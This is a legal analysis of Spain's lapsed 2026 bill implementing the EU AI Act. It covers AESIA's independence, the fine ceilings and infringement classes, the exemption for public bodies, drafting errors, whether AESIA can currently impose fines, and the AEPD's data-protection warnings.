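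The delay was a real safeguard, but the promise behind it was weaker than it appeared. The preamble describes six months as the time limit for adapting AESIA, but the binding provision only required the government to start the legislation in that time. It also left AESIA's new legal form open, citing an article of Spain's public sector law that covers several kinds of body, including independent authorities and state agencies, which AESIA already is. Until the reform, the bill named no specific supervisor for AI that influences voters. AESIA might have supervised it by default, which would have defeated the purpose of the delay. Ireland's bill of June 2026, by contrast, would itself establish an AI office as an independent statutory body, according to the Congreso de los Diputados dossier.

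For AESIA's other fields, only Article 70's general independence requirement applies. Conflicts of interest could arise there too, since AESIA would have supervised AI that public bodies use to decide on benefits while a social security official sat on its first council. The Secretary of State would also have presided over AESIA while heading the department that contained the notifying authority.

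The AEPD raised a related objection about its own independence. The version it reviewed would have let the ministry's Directorate-General for AI supervise and penalise the AEPD when it certified systems for border authorities. The final bill removed that power. It also allowed AESIA to help other supervisors exercise their official powers only if their independence was not affected. The government therefore accepted part of the AEPD's criticism before the bill reached Congress, but postponed the reform of AESIA itself to a later law.

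## What fines did the bill propose, and what can be enforced without it?

Spain's 2026 bill would have allowed fines of up to €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, for AI practices that the AI Act bans. The bill lapsed, and without it AESIA most likely cannot lawfully fine anyone under the AI Act. Other laws still apply to some uses of AI. In September and October 2026, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) used data protection law to warn a company and two town councils about AI systems they were planning.

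### The EU's ceilings

Article 99 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets three ceilings for the fines in national law:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including the transparency duties and those of providers and deployers of high-risk systems
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

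Large companies face the higher of the two figures, while small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, face the lower. Without that exception, a firm with a yearly turnover of €10 million could be fined €35 million for a single prohibited practice.

### Three classes of infringement

The bill classed infringements as very serious, serious or minor. Engaging in a prohibited practice was very serious, as was failing to report a serious incident, such as a death, involving a high-risk system.

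The bill classed most breaches of the high-risk rules as serious. These would have included a provider selling a system without the required conformity assessment, and an employer letting untrained staff oversee a CV-screening tool or not telling applicants that the tool was helping to decide on them. The bill also classed publishing an unlabelled deepfake, obstructing an inspection and giving an authority misleading information as serious.

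Minor infringements included giving an authority incomplete information and leaving contact details off a high-risk system. They also included police failing to request authorisation when using facial recognition on recorded footage to find a suspect. The 2025 draft had classed delaying that request by more than 72 hours as a serious infringement.

The 2026 bill set no penalty for employers who failed to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace, as Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires. The draft that the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital published in 2025 classed this breach as serious, and a catch-all clause made any unlisted breach minor. The bill contained neither provision. Labour law might still have applied, but AESIA could not have fined the employer.

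The table compares the fines in the two versions with the EU's ceilings. Percentages refer to worldwide turnover in the previous year.

| Infringement | AI Act ceiling | 2025 draft | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious: prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €7,500,001 to €35 million, or 2% to 7% | up to €35 million or 7% |
| Very serious: unreported serious incident | €15 million or 3% | €7,500,001 to €15 million, or 2% to 3% | up to €15 million or 3% |
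| Serious | mostly €15 million or 3% | €500,001 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% | up to €7.5 million or 1% |
| Minor | €15 million or 3%; for incomplete information, €7.5 million or 1% | €6,000 to €500,000, or 0.5% to 1% | up to €500,000 or 0.5% |

For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice would have been €140 million, because 7% of its turnover is more than €35 million. For a small firm with a turnover of €10 million, the lower figure applies, so the maximum would have been 7% of its turnover, or €700,000. The 2025 draft had the same maximums but also set minimum fines, which would have been €40 million for the large company and €200,000 for the small one.

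Removing the minimums gave supervisors more freedom to fit fines to each case. The bill also lowered the maximum fine for serious infringements. The €2 billion company could have been fined at most €20 million for selling a high-risk system that failed the AI Act's requirements, compared with €40 million under the draft and €60 million under Article 99. According to the bill's preamble, its maximums fit the EU's thresholds. That is true if Article 99 only caps the fines states may impose, but if it also requires them to make the full amount available, the bill fell well short for most high-risk duties.

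The 2025 draft based the maximum fine on the turnover of the whole corporate group, so that a large company could not lower it by acting through a small subsidiary. The 2026 bill dropped that rule and relied on a general EU definition of an enterprise, which left more room for dispute.

### Discounts, disconnection and deadlines

The bill offered companies a 25% reduction in their fine for admitting responsibility and another 25% for paying before the decision. A company that did both and gave up its right to appeal would have paid half. The 2025 draft offered large companies 20% for each step and reserved the 25% rate for small firms.

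A company could have avoided a fine for a minor infringement by admitting the breach and correcting it on time. It would instead have received a formal warning, which the authority would not have published. The draft had limited this option to small firms, but it had also let them use it for serious infringements if they compensated anyone they had harmed.

A supervisor could also have ordered a company to withdraw a product or disconnect an AI system. This applied to prohibited practices and to systems that had caused a serious incident, if the supervisor found that the system posed a serious or unacceptable risk to people. The 2025 draft made the measure compulsory in such cases. The ministry presented it as a new digital right, and gave the example of someone reporting a system that had caused the death of a relative. The final bill left the measure to the supervisor's discretion.

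The bill would have let supervisors block sales of an AI system or deactivate it for up to three months in an emergency, even before opening penalty proceedings.

If a company ignored the final decision, the supervisor could have imposed periodic penalty payments until it complied. Each payment could have been up to 10% of the original fine, or €14 million on a fine of €140 million. The company would have had at least a month to comply before each one.

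The bill gave supervisors 18 months to decide very serious and serious cases and nine months to decide minor ones. A case that overran would have lapsed, but the supervisor could have opened a new one within the limitation period. That period was five years for very serious infringements, three for serious ones and one for minor ones. AESIA would have published the penalties imposed by all the supervisors, with personal data removed, within 15 working days of hearing about them.

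### Should public bodies pay fines?

Article 99 lets each state decide how far to fine its own public authorities, and Spain chose not to fine them. If a ministry, a town council or a police force broke the rules, the supervisor would have declared the infringement, issued a warning and ordered corrections. Individual officials could still have faced disciplinary proceedings.

The main argument for this approach is that fining a public body only moves public money around. A hospital that paid €1 million to the treasury would have €1 million less for patients, and the official who bought the faulty system would lose nothing. An order to correct or stop using the system addresses the harm directly. Spanish data protection law already exempts most public bodies from fines.

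On the other hand, public bodies use AI for some of its most sensitive purposes, such as deciding on benefits, policing and border control, and people cannot switch to another provider. The exemption could also have distorted competition. The bill did not define the public sector for this purpose, but its definition of the *state* public sector included state-owned companies, so a state-owned company might have received a warning for conduct that would have got a private competitor fined millions.

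Warnings could deter public bodies if they had consequences for the people in charge, but the bill weakened those consequences. Under the 2025 draft, the supervisor would have reprimanded senior officials by job title in the official gazette if they had ignored technical reports or official requests. It would also have had to propose disciplinary action where there was enough evidence. The 2026 bill barred the supervisor from singling out individuals in the decision and only allowed it to inform the body's personnel department. The case for exempting public bodies from fines is reasonable, but it was stronger under the draft.

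### Facial recognition, general-purpose models and other drafting problems

The bill published by the Congreso de los Diputados classed the same police conduct as both a very serious and a serious infringement. Article 14 classed every prohibited practice as very serious, including the unlawful use of live facial recognition in public places, while Article 21 classed the use of live facial recognition outside the permitted cases as serious.

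Articles 14 and 21 both cover use that the AI Act does not permit at all. Most of Article 21's list concerns procedural failures, such as requesting authorisation too late or not deleting data, but applying the article only to those failures would not reconcile it with Article 14, because its first item covers unpermitted use. The 2025 draft avoided the problem by classing all these cases as very serious.

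Under Article 33 of the bill, an act that amounted to two infringements drew the graver penalty, so unlawful use would probably have counted as very serious. A police force could have argued that Article 21 was the more specific rule. Article 21 was also one of the bill's few organic provisions, whereas Article 14 was ordinary law.

The dispute would have had little effect on fines, because police forces are public bodies. But it would have determined whether a supervisor had three years or five to act. It could also have affected whether the supervisor could order the system disconnected as a penalty, because the bill linked that measure to very serious prohibited practices and serious incidents.

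The second problem was a contradiction over general-purpose models. Article 3 applied the law to their providers, but according to the preamble, the law excluded infringements that only the Commission supervises, including those involving such models. A law's articles prevail over its preamble, so the bill as written gave Spain a role that the preamble left to the Commission.

In practice the overlap was small. None of the bill's infringements concerned the specific duties of model providers, such as documenting how they trained a model. A company that made both a model and a high-risk system could have faced a Spanish fine for the system. That is consistent with the AI Act unless only the AI Office supervises the system. The infringements that applied to "any operator" left some risk. AESIA might have tried to fine a model provider for giving it incomplete information, and the provider could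 have answered that AESIA had no authority to ask. Limiting Article 3 to providers of AI systems would have solved the problem.

Two other parts of the bill needed correction in Congress. The bill set penalties for companies that failed to mark AI-generated images, audio and text, but it cited Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which concerns chatbots, instead of Article 50(2). The 2025 draft had cited the correct paragraph. The bill's Article 14 listed the AI Act's eight original bans by letter, so it set no penalty for the two that the EU added in July 2026, after the government had sent the bill to Congress.

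### Can AESIA fine anyone today?

According to *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar*, an El Plural news article of 16 September 2026, AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. The AI Act's chapter on penalties did begin to apply on 2 August 2025, and Spain's 2025 draft bill would have applied its fines for prohibited practices from the same day, but Spain had not passed the bill by then.

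The best argument that AESIA can impose penalties without the bill combines its statute with the AI Act. The statute, published by the BOE, provides for penalties "where appropriate", in line with European rules. Article 99 of the AI Act applies directly in Spain, and for prohibited practices it identifies both the forbidden conduct and the maximum fine. On this view, AESIA needs only these two texts.

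The Spanish constitution is the main obstacle to imposing fines without the bill. Article 25 bars punishment for conduct that was not an offence or administrative infringement under the legislation in force at the time. The Constitutional Court has interpreted "legislation" to mean that a law must define at least the essential elements of infringements and penalties, while a government regulation may only fill in the details. AESIA's statute is a royal decree, which is a regulation, and it lists no infringements or fines. Even if the 2022 start-up law gave the agency a general power to penalise, as a later ministerial order maintains, that law did not define what the agency could penalise.

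Article 99 of the AI Act does not clearly provide a basis for fines without the bill. An EU regulation can have the force of law, but this article instructs member states to set the rules on penalties. It leaves them to decide whether authorities or courts impose the fines and to what extent public bodies can be fined. The EU's data protection regulation, by contrast, directly gives supervisory authorities the power to fine. Spain has also not formally designated AESIA as the authority that enforces Article 5.

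The government's own texts also suggest that the ministry did not believe AESIA would soon be able to fine companies without a new law. According to the bill's preamble, only a law can define infringements, grade penalties and assign the power to impose them. The preamble to the 2025 draft described the new penalty rules as giving supervisors a legal basis for their work.

El Plural's claim is therefore probably wrong. A company fined by AESIA today would have strong grounds for appeal, and the courts would have to settle the matter. AESIA does not appear to have announced any fines.

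Article 25 does not bar corrective orders, because an order to change a system is not a punishment. AESIA could issue them under its statute's general mandate to supervise. However, the AI Act gives the strongest powers, such as access to source code, to designated market surveillance authorities, and AESIA has not been designated. A company could refuse to cooperate on that ground, and AESIA could not fine it for refusing.

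For now, the gap mainly affects the Article 5 bans and the transparency duties. Most high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 or later, so Spain still has time to adopt penalties for them. The bans have applied since February 2025, but Article 25 also prevents a new law from punishing violations committed before it took effect. A company that kept using a banned system after that date could be fined only for the use that came after it.

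The Commission's powers over general-purpose models do not depend on Spanish law. Individuals can also rely on the AI Act's bans in court, for example when claiming compensation, but they would have to bring and pay for the case themselves.

### What data protection law covers

The AEPD does not need the bill to act against AI systems that process personal data. On 23 September 2026 it announced a warning to a company that planned to use AI to analyse and score CVs, and possibly rank candidates, for jobs and internal transfers. According to the AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en el análisis* (2026), the company had told its staff about the tool but had not yet used it. The AEPD told the company to assess the risks to candidates and employees, carry out a full impact assessment if those risks were high, and explain clearly the tool's role in the evaluation.

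On 6 October the AEPD (2026) announced similar warnings to two town councils that were planning AI video surveillance. One project included facial detection or recognition. The other would have let operators search for people by clothing, hair, sex or age group, or from a photograph. The AEPD told the councils that they needed a specific purpose and had to show that the surveillance was necessary and proportionate. It did not object to the technology as such, but said that the availability of a tool did not justify using it.

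These warnings were preventive and carried no fines. But the AEPD issued them before anyone had used the systems, and in the CV case more than a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to such tools. It can also impose stronger penalties on private companies. Under EU data protection law, a company with a turnover of €2 billion that skips a required impact assessment can be fined up to €40 million, twice the bill's ceiling for a serious infringement.

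But data protection law is only a partial substitute. It mainly binds the organisation that decides how to use personal data, such as the employer, and often does not apply to the company that built the software. It does not require a chatbot to identify itself as AI, or a provider to test a system's accuracy and prepare technical documentation before selling it. If the town councils went ahead unlawfully, the AEPD could order them to stop but could not fine them. Labour, equality, consumer and product safety laws cover other harms, and each has its own enforcement authority, but none replaces the AI Act's rules on how companies must design and document their systems.

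### Can the Commission act against Spain?

If the Commission opened infringement proceedings against Spain over the missed deadline, it would first send a letter of formal notice and then a reasoned opinion. If Spain still did not comply, the Commission could take the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The bill's preamble, published ten months after the deadline, does not mention any such proceedings, but this is only weak evidence that none had begun.

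The threat of a financial penalty is also remote. When a state fails to report how it has transposed an EU directive, the Commission can ask the court for a fine the first time it brings the case. But the AI Act is a regulation, so the Commission would have to win one case and then, if Spain did not comply with the judgment, bring a second to seek a fine.
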